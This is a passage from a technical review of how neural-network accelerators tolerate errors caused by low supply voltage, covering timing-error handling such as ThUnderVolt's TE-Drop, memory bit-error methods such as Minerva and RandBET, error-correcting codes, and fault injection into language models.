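The neuron from the earlier examples, with a fourth product of 8 added, shows the effect. Suppose the second unit is late because going from −20 to 40 requires a long carry.

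| Unit | Product | Correct sum | Sum if the error passes through | Sum with TE-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 (late) | 60 | 40 | −65,496 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | −65,466 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 78 | −65,458 | 48 |

If the accelerator then divides by 16 to return to 8 bits, the correct result is 5 and TE-Drop gives 3. The uncorrected error gives −128, the lowest value a signed 8-bit number can hold.

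Zhang and colleagues write the output of a neuron under TE-Drop as:

y = Σ w(k) × a(k) × e(k − 1)

Here w(k) and a(k) are the weight and input of unit *k*, and e(k − 1) is 0 if the unit above it was late and 1 if it wasn't. The first unit has nothing above it, so e(0) is 1. For the neuron in the table, e(2) is 0 and the other e values are 1, so y = −20 + 60 + 0 + 8 = 48.

Losing one product is a large error in a sum of four but usually not in a sum of 256, because most trained weights are close to zero. At an error rate of 10%, a sum of 256 products loses about 25, and Zhang and colleagues found that their networks could tolerate error rates of roughly that size. Some of the lost products will still be important, because the timing of one unit determines whether the next unit's product is dropped, regardless of that product's size.

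TE-Drop resembles dropconnect, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen connections between neurons so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. The resemblance makes it plausible that a network can work with some connections missing. But dropconnect is normally used only during training, while TE-Drop removes connections from the finished network. Timing errors determine which connections it removes, so the choice depends on the data and on which units of a particular chip are slow. Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring ThUnderVolt for training as well.

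TE-Drop also can't correct errors in the bottom row of the array, because the last unit in a column has no successor. If 5% of operations are late, the last addition is late for one output in 20. Pandey (2021), in *Embracing Low-Power Systems with Improvement in Security and Energy-Efficiency*, considers these errors the most harmful, because the partial sums are largest there. An extra row that only passes sums along would probably fix this, and would add less than 0.4% to the number of units.

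### A different voltage for each layer

Some layers produce many more timing errors than others at the same voltage. At r = 0.65, the worst layer in a network had between 2 and 20 times the error rate of the best. In the two smaller networks of Zhang and colleagues, the deeper layers were worse, but in the two larger ones the earlier layers were. If all layers share one voltage, the worst layer limits the others. ThUnderVolt therefore sets the voltage layer by layer. The designer chooses a total error budget, which is the sum of the error rates of all layers, and the algorithm distributes it:

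1. Sort the layers by their error rate at the lowest allowed voltage, with the lowest rate first.
2. Divide the remaining budget by the number of layers still to be set. This is the target for the next layer.
3. Give that layer the lowest voltage at which its error rate stays within the target.
4. Subtract the layer's error rate from the remaining budget and return to step 2.

The paper's pseudocode differs from this description in two lines, apparently by mistake. One line subtracts each layer's error rate from the total budget instead of the remaining budget. The other picks the smallest permitted error rate instead of the largest, and using the smallest would keep every layer near full voltage.

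Take a network with three layers, a budget of 9% and these invented error rates:

| Underscaling ratio r | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 0.4% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0.3% | 1% |

Layer A comes first, with a target of 9 / 3 = 3%. It can run at r = 0.65, where its error rate is 1%, leaving 8% of the budget. Layer B's target is 8 / 2 = 4%, so it runs at 0.70 and uses 3%. Layer C can use the remaining 5%, so it runs at 0.75 instead of the 0.80 that a fixed 3% share would require. The algorithm starts with the layers that make the fewest errors because they leave unused budget for later layers.

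By the square law, the three layers save 58%, 51% and 44% of their energy, or 51% on average if they do equal work. A single voltage for all three would have to be r = 0.75, because the error rates add up to 10.4% at 0.70, and it would save 44%. Zhang and colleagues also found that setting the voltage for each layer consistently beat using a single voltage on the four real networks.

A designer can find the error rates by simulating the chip or by measuring them on the finished chip. To measure them, Zhang and colleagues added circuits that count the error signals down each column and along the bottom row. These counters take up less than 10% of the area, and the chip can turn them off once its voltages are set. Each chip needs its own measurement because transistors vary from chip to chip.

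The method treats errors in all layers as equally harmful and ignores how much energy each layer uses. It also requires a power supply that can change voltage quickly, because a layer may run for only a few thousand cycles, which is a few microseconds at 1 GHz. The controller on the 2006 Razor chip took about 60 milliseconds to raise the voltage by 130 millivolts.

### Savings in simulation

Zhang and colleagues simulated the chip rather than building it. They described a 256 × 256 array in a hardware description language, mapped it to a library of 45-nanometre logic gates, and simulated the delay of each gate. They ran 1,792 inputs through each of four networks, using 256 to pick the voltages and the other 1,536 to measure the result. For each network, they chose the voltages that used the least energy while keeping the loss of accuracy below 1%.

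| Network and task | Accuracy without errors | Array energy saved | Average r implied by 1 − r² | Saving if the array uses 80% of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 98.15% | 56% | 0.66 | 45% |
| Reuters, news topics | 91.32% | 56% | 0.66 | 45% |
| TIMIT, speech sounds | 73.91% | 50% | 0.71 | 40% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet photographs | 76.33% (right answer in top five) | 36.3% | 0.80 | 29% |

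The last two columns are calculated from the reported savings. The paper's headline savings range from 34.36% to 57.75%. The lower end corresponds to an average ratio of about 0.81, and the upper end to r = 0.65. Since replay and ignoring errors both save at most about 20%, dropping products saves a further 16 to 36 percentage points of array energy, with the smallest gain for AlexNet, the hardest task.

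ThUnderVolt saves about the same proportion of energy on an array that already skips multiplications by zero as on one that doesn't, and the two techniques together cut the array's energy by 73% to 89%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the simulation for 50 virtual chips with random variation in their transistors, the average savings stayed the same.

Each MAC unit has 40 flip-flops, and Razor protects 14 of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this protection uses 3.35% of power. Their reported saving of 57.75% exactly matches the square law, which suggests that they didn't subtract this overhead. Subtracting it would reduce the saving to about 56%. The 3.35% estimate may also be too low. On the 2006 processor, Razor flip-flops and the buffers that slow down short paths used about 2.9% of the power, although Razor protected only 7.4% of the flip-flops. ThUnderVolt protects 35%, and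 its shadow sample comes half a cycle late, so every path into a protected flip-flop must take at least half a cycle.

The half-cycle delay also limits how far the voltage can drop. The shadow flip-flop samples at 1.5 cycles, but a path that first fails at r = 0.9 would take about 1.54 cycles at r = 0.65, by the delay law with the illustrative values used earlier. The real limit depends on the process, though r = 0.65 is probably close to the lowest voltage at which Razor could still catch these errors.

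In a comparison with their own design, Maras and colleagues list ThUnderVolt's saving on AlexNet as 45%, higher than the 36.3% that Zhang and colleagues reported. They note that the figure excludes the memory.

### Estimating the errors faster

Simulating every gate in such an array is very slow. Zhang and Garg (2018) estimated in *FATE* that a full simulation of AlexNet on 256 images would take 384 hours. The ThUnderVolt simulation of AlexNet therefore covered only 32 randomly chosen columns of the array's 256. The other 224 received random errors at the rate observed in those 32.

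FATE tests this shortcut and adds another, a small neural network called DelayNet that predicts how long a MAC unit will take. Its 72 input bits encode the weight and the current and previous values of the input and partial sum. Zhang and Garg trained it on a million simulated operations in under ten minutes. Because it predicts the delay instead of whether an error occurs, designers can reuse it at any voltage or clock speed.

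Sampling 32 columns made the simulations eight times faster, with estimated error rates off by 2% to 4%. DelayNet made the simulations 3 to 59 times faster, with estimates off by 3% to 6%. On the three smaller networks, classification accuracy was within 2% of the value from a full simulation, but Zhang and Garg could not check this on AlexNet. The difference can exceed the 1% loss that ThUnderVolt allows, so the AlexNet result is less certain than the other three.

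Zhang and Garg then used the method to compare two's complement with sign-magnitude, the format that made late bits less harmful in DNN ENGINE. Sign-magnitude didn't change the worst-case delay of a MAC unit, but units with small negative weights were faster on average because fewer high bits switched. With TE-Drop on AlexNet, sign-magnitude saved 18% more energy at the same accuracy, or raised accuracy by up to 14.45% at the same energy. It helped less on the small networks, which already did well with two's complement.

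### Predicting errors near the threshold voltage

A group led by Sanghamitra Roy and Koushik Chakraborty at Utah State University developed several successors to ThUnderVolt. The group starts from a supply of 0.45 V, just above the threshold voltage, where a TPU-like array runs without errors at only 67 MHz, and raises the clock speed at that voltage until errors appear. *GreenTPU* (2019) introduced their first design, and Pandey describes it in full.

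GreenTPU relies on multiplications being slow only for certain changes of input. Pandey calculated the delay for every combination of weight, previous input and new input, 16.8 million in all, and only 3.6% of the delays were longer than 60% of the clock cycle. Each input passes through all 256 units in its row, so a change of input that makes one unit late will probably delay others too. In a simulation with 1,000 MNIST images, more than 85% of the error-causing changes recorded in each row were repeats of changes recorded at other units.

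GreenTPU therefore adds a small control circuit at the start of each row. When a unit is late, Razor and TE-Drop handle the error, and the control circuit records which of the input's eight bits changed. The circuit stores ten of these patterns and compares each new input with them. If an input closely matches one, the circuit raises the supply voltage of the row's units from 0.45 V to 0.65 V, a group at a time, as the input travels past. Each unit connects to both supplies and can switch within one clock cycle, which lasts about 15 nanoseconds at this low speed.

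In simulations of eight small networks, GreenTPU had about a hundredth as many errors as TE-Drop alone. It ran at two to three times the error-free speed and lost an average of 3% accuracy on seven of the eight. The voltage boosts used at most about 6% of the array's energy. A version that raised the voltage only after an error occurred did little better than TE-Drop, so most of the benefit came from predicting errors.

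*GreenTPU* reports in its abstract two to three times the performance of TE-Drop. But Pandey found that TE-Drop kept its accuracy at up to 1.4 times the error-free speed, so the gain over TE-Drop is probably closer to 1.4 to 2.1 times. GreenTPU's accuracy loss is also about three times what ThUnderVolt allowed.

### Correcting the sum without dropping anything

EFFORT, from the same group, corrects the late sum and keeps the next product. Gundi (2023), in *Reclaiming Fault Resilience and Energy Efficiency with Enhanced Performance*, found that the adder in a MAC unit needs less than half a clock cycle and has to wait for the multiplier, so a corrected sum that arrives halfway through the cycle is still in time for the next addition. In the four-product example, the third unit would receive 40, add 30 and pass on 70, giving the correct final sum of 78. DNN ENGINE used the same spare time to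 let late totals through a latch.

EFFORT also stops the clocks of idle units while data moves into and out of the array. In simulation, the array ran at up to 2.5 times the error-free speed with an average accuracy loss of 4% on six of eight networks. It used up to 27% less power than TE-Drop, but that comparison favours EFFORT because idle units could stop their clocks under TE-Drop too. Protecting only the top 8 bits of each sum instead of all 24 gave much worse accuracy at high speeds. The correction circuit raises a MAC unit's gate count from 212 to 240.

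Two findings count against the approach. Gundi's simulations used a 15-nanometre gate library, in which the multiplier was the slow part. In the 2-nanometre array that Maras and colleagues simulated, the slowest paths ran through the accumulator's adder. If newer processes are typically like this, they leave less time for a late correction. By Gundi's own figures, EFFORT at best reached 85% of the energy efficiency of a TPU at normal voltage. At 67 MHz, every operation takes so long that leakage uses a large share of the energy. A near-threshold array needs very little power, which matters in a small device, but it doesn't necessarily use less energy for the same work.

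As the clock gets faster, some signals arrive even after the shadow sample, and Razor can't detect them. Gundi's next design, PREDITOR, estimates when these undetectable errors will occur. Data moves through the array as a diagonal wave, so the number of working units rises, peaks and falls, and the number of errors follows a similar curve. PREDITOR counts the detectable errors at the start of a matrix multiplication, works out when the peak will come and raises the voltage for those cycles. It prevented up to 68% of the undetectable errors. Gundi reports three to five times the performance of both TE-Drop and a Razor design that, like EFFORT, corrects late sums within the cycle. Average accuracy loss was less than 3% on five of eight datasets. PREDITOR added 7.7% to the area and 2.5% to the power.

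In the group's later work, *STRIVE* (Gundi, Roy and Chakraborty, 2025) searches each finished chip for units that are slow because of manufacturing variation, and corrects their results by borrowing time. *Dynamic Slack-Aware Clocking for Near-Threshold Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* (Nadeem, Roy and Chakraborty) adjusts the clock to the operation instead of fixing it for the worst case, using simple signs of a slow operation, such as how many input bits have changed.

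### Do shadow flip-flops scale?

ThUnderVolt needs 14 Razor flip-flops per MAC unit, or 917,504 for the whole array. The full version of EFFORT protects 24 bits per unit, or almost 1.6 million bits in total. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that such designs "lack scalability in modern accelerators". Their comparison of protection methods rates Razor high for error detection but low for hardware efficiency, scalability and compatibility with accelerators, citing both ThUnderVolt and EFFORT.

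These ratings are not measurements. The overhead shouldn't grow as a share of the array's power as units are added, because every unit has the same extra circuit and TE-Drop needs no signal that crosses the whole array. The objection is stronger when applied to design work, because an engineer has to change the MAC unit itself, pad its short paths, check the timing of the shadow samples, and repeat all of this for each new process. *SCISSORS*, a design for near-threshold arrays, avoids timing-error detection circuits because of their overhead and complexity, and uses checksums to find errors instead. The checksum circuits in *ReaLM* sit along the edges of the array, so their number grows with the length of its sides, while the number of Razor flip-flops grows with its area.

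## What happens when low voltage corrupts the stored weights?

Low voltage can cause timing errors in an accelerator's arithmetic, and it can also make the memory return the wrong weights before the arithmetic starts. Designers still have good reason to undervolt the memory, because it uses a large share of the accelerator's energy.

### Weak cells in fixed places

In a typical six-transistor SRAM cell, four transistors store the bit on one side of the cell and its opposite on the other, and two connect the cell to a pair of wires called bit lines. Before a read, the chip charges both lines. When the cell connects to them, the side storing a 0 drains one line, and the charge from that line raises the side's voltage. The cell keeps its bit at full voltage, but at low voltage a weak cell flips and stays flipped until the chip writes to it again.

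Small random differences between transistors make some memory cells weaker than others, and these differences are permanent once the chip is manufactured. The faults therefore occur in the same cells every time, but those cells differ from chip to chip. A cell that fails at one voltage will very probably also fail at any lower one, so the set of failing cells grows as the voltage falls. Errors from sums that finish late, by contrast, vary with the data.

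The set of failing cells grows quickly as the voltage drops. *Shift-and-Safe* (Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero, 2024) models an accelerator memory using fault maps from an FPGA that makes no memory errors at 0.6 V. The last column below is calculated from the paper's numbers and assumes that cells fail independently.

| Supply voltage | 16-bit words with a faulty cell | Implied share of faulty cells |
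|---|---|---|
| 0.54 V | 1.1% | 0.07% |
| 0.53 V | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.52 V | 23.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.51 V | 55.9% | 5% |

That is a tenfold increase for about every 16 millivolts the voltage drops, somewhat steeper than on the Razor chips, where it took 24 millivolts. The FPGA stopped working below 0.54 V, so the last three rows come from a model fitted to its behaviour at higher voltages.

The energy saved at a given error rate depends on the baseline voltage. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, measure savings from Vmin, the lowest voltage at which the memory makes no errors, so their figures exclude the saving from removing the guardband. On 14-nanometre SRAM, a network that tolerates 1% wrong bits saves roughly 30% of the energy per memory access. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Binary Transformers with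 Approximate Memories*, cite a 71.6% saving in dynamic power at the same error rate for a 28-nanometre memory. If power scales with the square of voltage, that saving would require cutting the voltage by nearly half, so the baseline is presumably the nominal voltage. They also cite a 56% saving at 76% of Vmin, where more than 10% of bits are wrong. The square law gives a saving of only 42% there, so the 56% may well be the energy that remains.

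### Minerva: mask the faulty bits

The Harvard group behind DNN ENGINE had worked on this problem a little earlier in *Minerva* (Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues, 2016). They designed a low-power accelerator for small fully connected networks and, as the last step, lowered the voltage of its memories. They simulated 40-nanometre SRAM to get fault rates, flipped random weight bits in software at those rates, and repeated each test 500 times. On MNIST they allowed the error to rise by 0.14 percentage points, which is how much it varies between training runs.

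Without protection, the network exceeded that limit when fewer than one cell in 10,000 was faulty. Above one in 1,000, its predictions were no better than random guesses. An extra parity bit per word would have detected only odd numbers of errors, without showing which bit was wrong. Reagen and colleagues chose Razor sampling on each column of the memory, which identifies the suspect bits. They estimated its overhead at 12.8% of the weight memory's power and 0.3% of its area.

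They didn't try to recover the lost bit. Minerva instead has two masking rules that push a damaged weight towards zero:

- **Word masking** sets the whole weight to zero.
- **Bit masking** replaces each suspect bit with a copy of the sign bit.

If the second-highest bit of an 8-bit weight of 6 (0000 0110) flips, the weight becomes 70. Word masking sets the whole weight to 0, while bit masking replaces the damaged bit with a copy of the sign bit, 0, and restores 6. For −6 (1111 1010), the same flip gives −70, and copying the sign bit, now 1, restores −6. In a small weight, the upper bits all equal the sign bit, so bit masking repairs the most dangerous errors exactly. After a fault in a lower bit, it can leave the weight slightly closer to zero.

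Word masking let the network tolerate about ten times as many faults as it could with no protection. Bit masking let it tolerate 44 times as many as word masking, with up to 4.4% of all cells faulty, so Reagen and colleagues could lower the memory voltage by more than 200 millivolts.

Minerva used 8.1 times less power than its baseline, averaged over five datasets. Shorter number formats cut power by a factor of 1.5, skipping small activations cut it by 2.0, and low-voltage memory cut it by 2.7. Low-voltage memory had the largest factor but saved the least power, because it applied only to what remained after the other two. Of every 100 milliwatts in the baseline, shorter formats removed 33, skipping removed another 33, and low voltage removed 21.

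Some of those 21 would have been available without fault tolerance. At 0.7 V, the simulated memory used about half its original power, and its fault rate still looked negligible. Reagen and colleagues argue that voltage noise, heat and ageing push the real fault rate well above the simulated one, so a chip needs the protection even at 0.7 V.

These results come from simulation. The power estimates were within about 12% of those from a full chip layout, but the group hadn't yet fabricated the chip. A more serious doubt is that a cell that has already flipped may deliver its wrong value on time. Razor would then probably miss the error, and Minerva would use the corrupted weight without masking it.

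### MATIC: train around one chip's faults

If the faults stay in the same places, a designer can find them once and train the network to tolerate them. Reagen and colleagues knew of this idea but rejected it because it requires retraining the network for every chip. In *MATIC* (2017, published at the DATE conference in 2018), Kim, Howe and colleagues at the University of Washington accepted this requirement and tested the approach on a real chip.

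One approach is to lower the memory voltage, record which cells fail, and train the network with those faults in place, so that the healthy weights compensate for the damaged ones. After training, the chip has to stay near the voltage that the training assumed, but heat and ageing shift the point at which cells fail. MATIC handles this with canaries, which are cells whose early failure signals a problem. It uses eight per memory block, taken from the cells that hold the weights. A controller can then adjust the voltage to the conditions on the chip instead of keeping a fixed margin for the worst case.

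On the 65-nanometre chip, the first errors appeared at 0.53 V, and by 0.50 V 28% of the cells were failing. MATIC allowed overscaling of up to 60 to 80 millivolts. Depending on how Kim and colleagues set the voltages and the clock, the chip used 1.4, 2.5 or 3.3 times less energy than at its nominal voltage. These savings include those from removing the whole guardband. They report that, at a fixed low voltage, MATIC's training cut application error by a factor of up to 18.6.

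### Random bit error training: one network for any chip

Stutz and colleagues wanted a network that would work on any chip without testing the chip first. They combined three measures that change the network and leave the hardware as it is. A longer paper, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), refines these measures.

The first measure concerns quantisation, the conversion of each weight to a small whole number. In the usual method, the designer takes the largest weight, q, and divides the range from −q to q into equal steps. With *m* bits the step is:

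Δ = q / (2^(m−1) − 1)

The chip stores each weight divided by Δ, rounded down. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by Δ, and flipping the top bit changes it by about q. If one large weight sets q for the entire network, a top-bit flip in any layer changes a weight by about that same q.

Details of how weights are converted to integers hardly affect normal accuracy but made a large difference when bits flipped. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an 8-bit network with one weight range for all layers had 4.6% test error, which rose to 86% when 0.05% of its weight bits were flipped. Giving each layer its own range cut the 86% to 5.5%. Stutz and colleagues then let each layer's range start and end anywhere, stored the weights as unsigned integers, and rounded to the nearest step instead of down. Together, these changes cut the error from 24.8% to 11.3% with 0.5% of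 bits flipped. In a 4-bit network, rounding down instead of to the nearest step raised the error from 5.8% to 90%.

The second measure is weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a narrow range during training. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1 and another is 0.05. The table uses the simple formula above, with 8 bits in two's complement.

| | Largest weight 1 | Weights clipped to ±0.1 |
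|---|---|---|
| Step Δ | 0.00787 | 0.000787 |
| Stored number for 0.05 | 6 | 63 |
| After the top bit flips | −122 | −65 |
| Weight the chip uses | −0.961 | −0.051 |
| Size of the error | 1.008 | 0.101 |

The error is ten times smaller, but that does not by itself make the network more robust. If all the weights shrank by a factor of ten, the errors would shrink with them and the network would be exactly as fragile as before. Limiting the weights during training helps because the usual training objective rewards confident answers, which need large outputs, and a network with small weights can produce large outputs only by using many weights together.

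Without clipping, a neuron that has to reach a total of 2 from inputs of 1 can do it with two weights of 1. A top-bit flip in one of them cuts the total to about 1. If weights are clipped at 0.1, the neuron needs twenty of them, and the same flip cuts the total only to about 1.9.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network with label smoothing, which favours less confident answers. If the explanation is right, this training should do less to spread the network's computation across many weights. Label smoothing raised the test error at 1% flipped bits from 13.1% to 29.4%.

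The third measure, which they call RandBET, flips bits during training. Each step goes as follows:

1. Clip the weights and quantise them.
2. Run a batch of images and compute how the weights should change.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability *p*, run the same batch again and compute the changes a second time.
4. Apply both sets of changes to the clean weights.

The bit flips change at every training step, so the network can't adapt to a particular pattern. Training sometimes failed when the flips were present from the start, so Stutz and colleagues introduced them only after the network had learned something.

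These are the CIFAR-10 test errors for 8-bit networks:

| Method | No flipped bits | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quantisation only | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| With clipping at 0.1 | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| With clipping and random flips in training | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| The same, with a clipping limit per layer | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

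Clipping provides most of the robustness at bit error rates up to 1% and adds almost no training time. Training with random bit flips matters more at higher rates and for 4-bit weights. In the 2021 version, the full method saves about 20% of the energy with 8-bit weights, for at most 0.8 percentage points of extra test error, and about 30% with 4-bit weights, for 2 points. These savings are measured relative to Vmin and apply only to memory accesses, so the percentage saved across a complete accelerator is smaller.

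Networks tolerated fewer bit errors on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes than CIFAR-10, flipping 0.001% of the bits raised the error of an ordinarily quantised network by more than 7 points, and training with random flips helped less.

### Why one chip's pattern doesn't carry over

Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on a single fixed pattern of flipped bits, as a stand-in for MATIC and similar methods. With 2.5% of the bits flipped in that pattern, test error was 7.9%. When they tested the same network with only 1% flipped, a subset of the same bits that corresponds to a higher voltage, error rose to 14.1%. The network had presumably learned to compensate for particular wrong values, and this compensation caused errors when some of those values were correct. Clipping reduced this problem but didn't protect against other patterns. A clipped network had 7.4% error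 on the pattern it was trained with and 61.6% on random patterns with the same percentage of flipped bits.

The second result matters for MATIC because it means that a network trained for one chip is no use on another. The first may be less of a problem in practice, because it assumes that a failing cell inverts whatever bit it holds. A real weak cell often has a preferred state, and if the designer writes that state, the cell also reads correctly at any higher voltage. However, Stutz and colleagues report the same failures with fault patterns measured on real chips.

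RandBET, which trains networks with random bit flips, handled fault patterns measured on chips well. On one chip the faults were scattered at random, and the network had 7.6% error when about 2.75% of the bits were wrong. On another, the faults lined up along columns of the memory, so they could hit the top bits of many weights at once. The error there was 7.3% with only 1.1% of the bits wrong. The tests applied the fault maps to the weights in software and did not run the networks on an undervolted accelerator.

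### Faults in activations

The same memories also hold activations, the values passed from one layer to the next, and training a network to tolerate wrong weights doesn't make it tolerate wrong activations. With 0.5% of activation bits flipped after every block of layers, a RandBET network still had a test error of about 20%. Training with flips in weights, inputs and activations together reduced this to 13.5%, but raised the error on a fault-free chip from 4.8% to 9.3%.

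Toca-Díaz and colleagues, at the University of Zaragoza, tackled activations with hardware and left the network alone. Factory tests find the faulty cells, and two extra bits per 16-bit word record how the memory should treat it. The treatment depends on where the faults are:

- If they are in the lower half of the word, the memory shifts the value two places up before storing it and back down after reading it. A fault then lands two bits lower in the value, where it does a quarter of the damage. The shift discards the two highest bits below the sign, which were both zero in 99.9% of activations.
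- If they are in the upper half, the memory also reverses the order of the bits, so the faults fall on the least important ones.
- If they are in both halves, the chip keeps a spare copy in a memory bank that stays at the safe 0.6 V. Most layers don't fill the memory, so this bank is usually free.

In simulation with six image networks, the design kept the original accuracy at 0.52 V, where nearly a quarter of the words had a fault. At 0.51 V the networks still recovered most of their accuracy, but three of them slowed down considerably because they used the safe bank so often. The design increases the memory's area by 15.4%.

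At 0.52 V the activation memory used 40% less energy than at the nominal 0.9 V, but only 11% less than at the error-free 0.6 V. About 33 of the 40 percentage points therefore come from removing the guardband. If energy scaled with the square of the voltage, going from 0.6 V to 0.52 V would save 25%, but leakage, the extra circuits and the safe bank offset more than half of that. A shorter paper by the same group, *Ensuring the Accuracy of CNN Accelerators Supplied at Ultra-Low Voltage*, stops at 0.53 V and reports savings of 37.7% and 8.2% against the same two voltages. Both papers' figures cover only the activation memory.

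### What error-correcting codes can and cannot do

The usual error-correcting code for memory, SECDED, adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 12.5% more storage. It can correct one wrong bit in the word and detect two. Whether this is enough depends on how often a word has two or more errors:

| Bit error rate | 64-bit words with two or more errors |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 520 |
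| 1% | 1 in 7 |

The last row is the 13.5% that Stutz and colleagues give as their reason for not relying on codes, and the first two rows follow from the same calculation. At low error rates, a code removes nearly all the errors. But each tenfold increase in the error rate makes uncorrectable words almost a hundred times more common, and on the Zaragoza memory, lowering the voltage by only about 16 millivolts causes a tenfold increase. In that group's simulations, a network with a SECDED code on every 16-bit word lost nearly 20% of its accuracy at 0.57 V, only 30 millivolts below the error-free voltage. Their shorter paper puts the failure at 0.56 V.

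An error-correcting code also protects unimportant bits as heavily as important ones. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD measured how much each bit position matters. In 16 models for text, images and speech, they flipped the same bit position in every number of a chosen set of intermediate values. Many large models use BF16, a 16-bit format with a sign bit, eight bits for the exponent (the power of two that sets a number's scale) and seven for the fraction. In that format, flipping any one of the four lowest bits lowered quality by less than 1%, the paper's threshold for leaving a bit unprotected.

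How much a flipped bit changes a weight depends on the bit's position and the number format. Flipping the fourth-lowest fraction bit of a BF16 weight changes it by at most about 6%. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. A single flip in an 8-bit integer weight changes it by at most about the size of the layer's largest weight.

AMD's design protects the sign and exponent with the full SECDED code, the upper fraction bits with a weaker code, and the lower fraction bits with none. The circuits that compute the code take up 27.8% less area than they would with uniform protection. The unprotected bits sit in a separate part of the memory that can run at a lower voltage, which adds about 4% to the memory's area. This cuts the energy of a BF16 read by about 17%, not counting the energy used by the circuits that connect the two voltages.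 Undervolting only the unimportant bits saves less energy than undervolting everything, but it needs no retraining and no fault map.

### One-bit weights and off-chip memory

One-bit weights avoid the large errors that a flipped top bit causes in multi-bit weights. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a language model for tasks such as classifying sentences, whose weights can only be +α or −α. If a share *p* of the weights flips at random, each weighted sum averages 1 − 2*p* times its correct value, or 80% of it at a 10% error rate.

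The version called BinaryBERT classified 90.6% of question-and-answer pairs correctly with 4-bit activations. Its accuracy began to fall when more than 5% of bits were flipped, and at 10% it was 66%. With 8-bit activations, accuracy began to fall at a smaller percentage of flipped bits, and at 10% it was no better than chance. The other version, BIT, lost 12 points of accuracy at 10% with 8-bit activations but only 3.7 with 1-bit activations, probably because coarse activations round away more of the errors.

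Gao and colleagues then found that protecting around 5% of the weights made the models much more robust. These critical weights are scattered through each matrix, and a list of their positions would take up memory. But swapping certain rows and columns of a transformer's matrices in matching pairs doesn't change its output. They used such swaps to move most of the critical weights into the first few rows and columns, which the chip can store in triplicate or with a strong error-correcting code. In simulation, this recovered most of the accuracy lost at a 10% error rate. Both tasks had only two possible answers, whereas a model that writes text can go wrong in far more ways.

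Large models keep most of their weights in DRAM, the memory outside the processor, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Lowering the voltage or refreshing the charge less often saves energy but causes errors. Gao and colleagues cite measurements in which undervolted DRAM reached error rates of 10% or more. EDEN, a 2019 design by Skanda Koppula and colleagues, applied an approach much like MATIC's to DRAM. As Stutz and colleagues describe it, EDEN trains the network with a memory's measured errors and also chooses where in the DRAM each weight goes, so it needs these measurements for every memory.

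Recent work on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside data-centre accelerators, accepts errors to make the memory cheaper rather than to lower its voltage. HBM is expensive partly because makers build strong error correction into it. HBM3 uses 12.5% of its internal storage for this, twice the share in ordinary DDR5 memory, according to *RangeGuard* (2026). In *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, Xie, Haq and colleagues (2025) propose removing the built-in correction and leaving all of it to the memory controller, with stronger protection for more important data. With one bit in 1,000 wrong, their simulated system kept 78% of its speed when running language models. Accuracy stayed at 97% or more of the error-free level on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and at 94% or more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their proposal is for memory at normal voltage, and they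 don't estimate what undervolting would save.

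## Which errors change a language model's output?

Most of these experiments used networks that pick one label from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so one wrong value can change the rest of the answer. Designers also can't easily train a large language model to tolerate hardware errors, as MATIC did with small networks, because retraining costs too much. In *ReaLM*, Xie and colleagues therefore added different kinds of errors to already trained models and measured which ones did harm.

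### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, this list has 4,096 entries. The model updates the hidden states in 32 similar blocks, one after another, mostly by multiplying matrices.

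The attention part of a block lets each token draw on earlier ones. Three matrix products, Q, K and V, turn every hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The product QKᵀ scores a token's query against the keys of the tokens before it, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights between 0 and 1. The block averages the values with these weights, and a last product, O, turns the average into an update for the hidden state.

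The feed-forward part works on each token separately, expanding its hidden state into a longer list of numbers and then shrinking it back. In OPT, an older Meta model, the FC1 layer expands it and FC2 shrinks it. In LLaMA, Up and Gate expand it and Down shrinks it.

The block adds the outputs of O and of FC2 or Down to the hidden state. A normalisation step then rescales the hidden state to a standard size before the next part of the network uses it.

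### Flipping bits in 32-bit sums

Fault injection means flipping bits in a running model, usually in software, to see how the output changes. Xie and colleagues did this with OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They converted the inputs of each matrix product to 8 bits, computed the sums in 32 bits, and flipped bits in those sums before the model used them. They assumed that the memory returns correct weights, because error-correcting codes can protect it.

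The *ReaLM* experiments target the high bits, where late signals do most of their damage. This matches the timing analysis in *CREATE*, where Xie and colleagues found that errors in the low bits stay within the ordinary range of the data. Many of the *ReaLM* experiments flip bit 30, which is worth about 1.07 billion. Each result of O in LLaMA-2-7B adds 4,096 products of two 8-bit numbers, so a correct sum can never exceed about 67 million, one-sixteenth the size of the error.

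Errors in low bits had a negligible effect. In K, the harm levelled off towards the highest bits, because the accelerator scales K's output back to 8 bits and caps it at 127. O's output stays in floating point, so it has no such cap.

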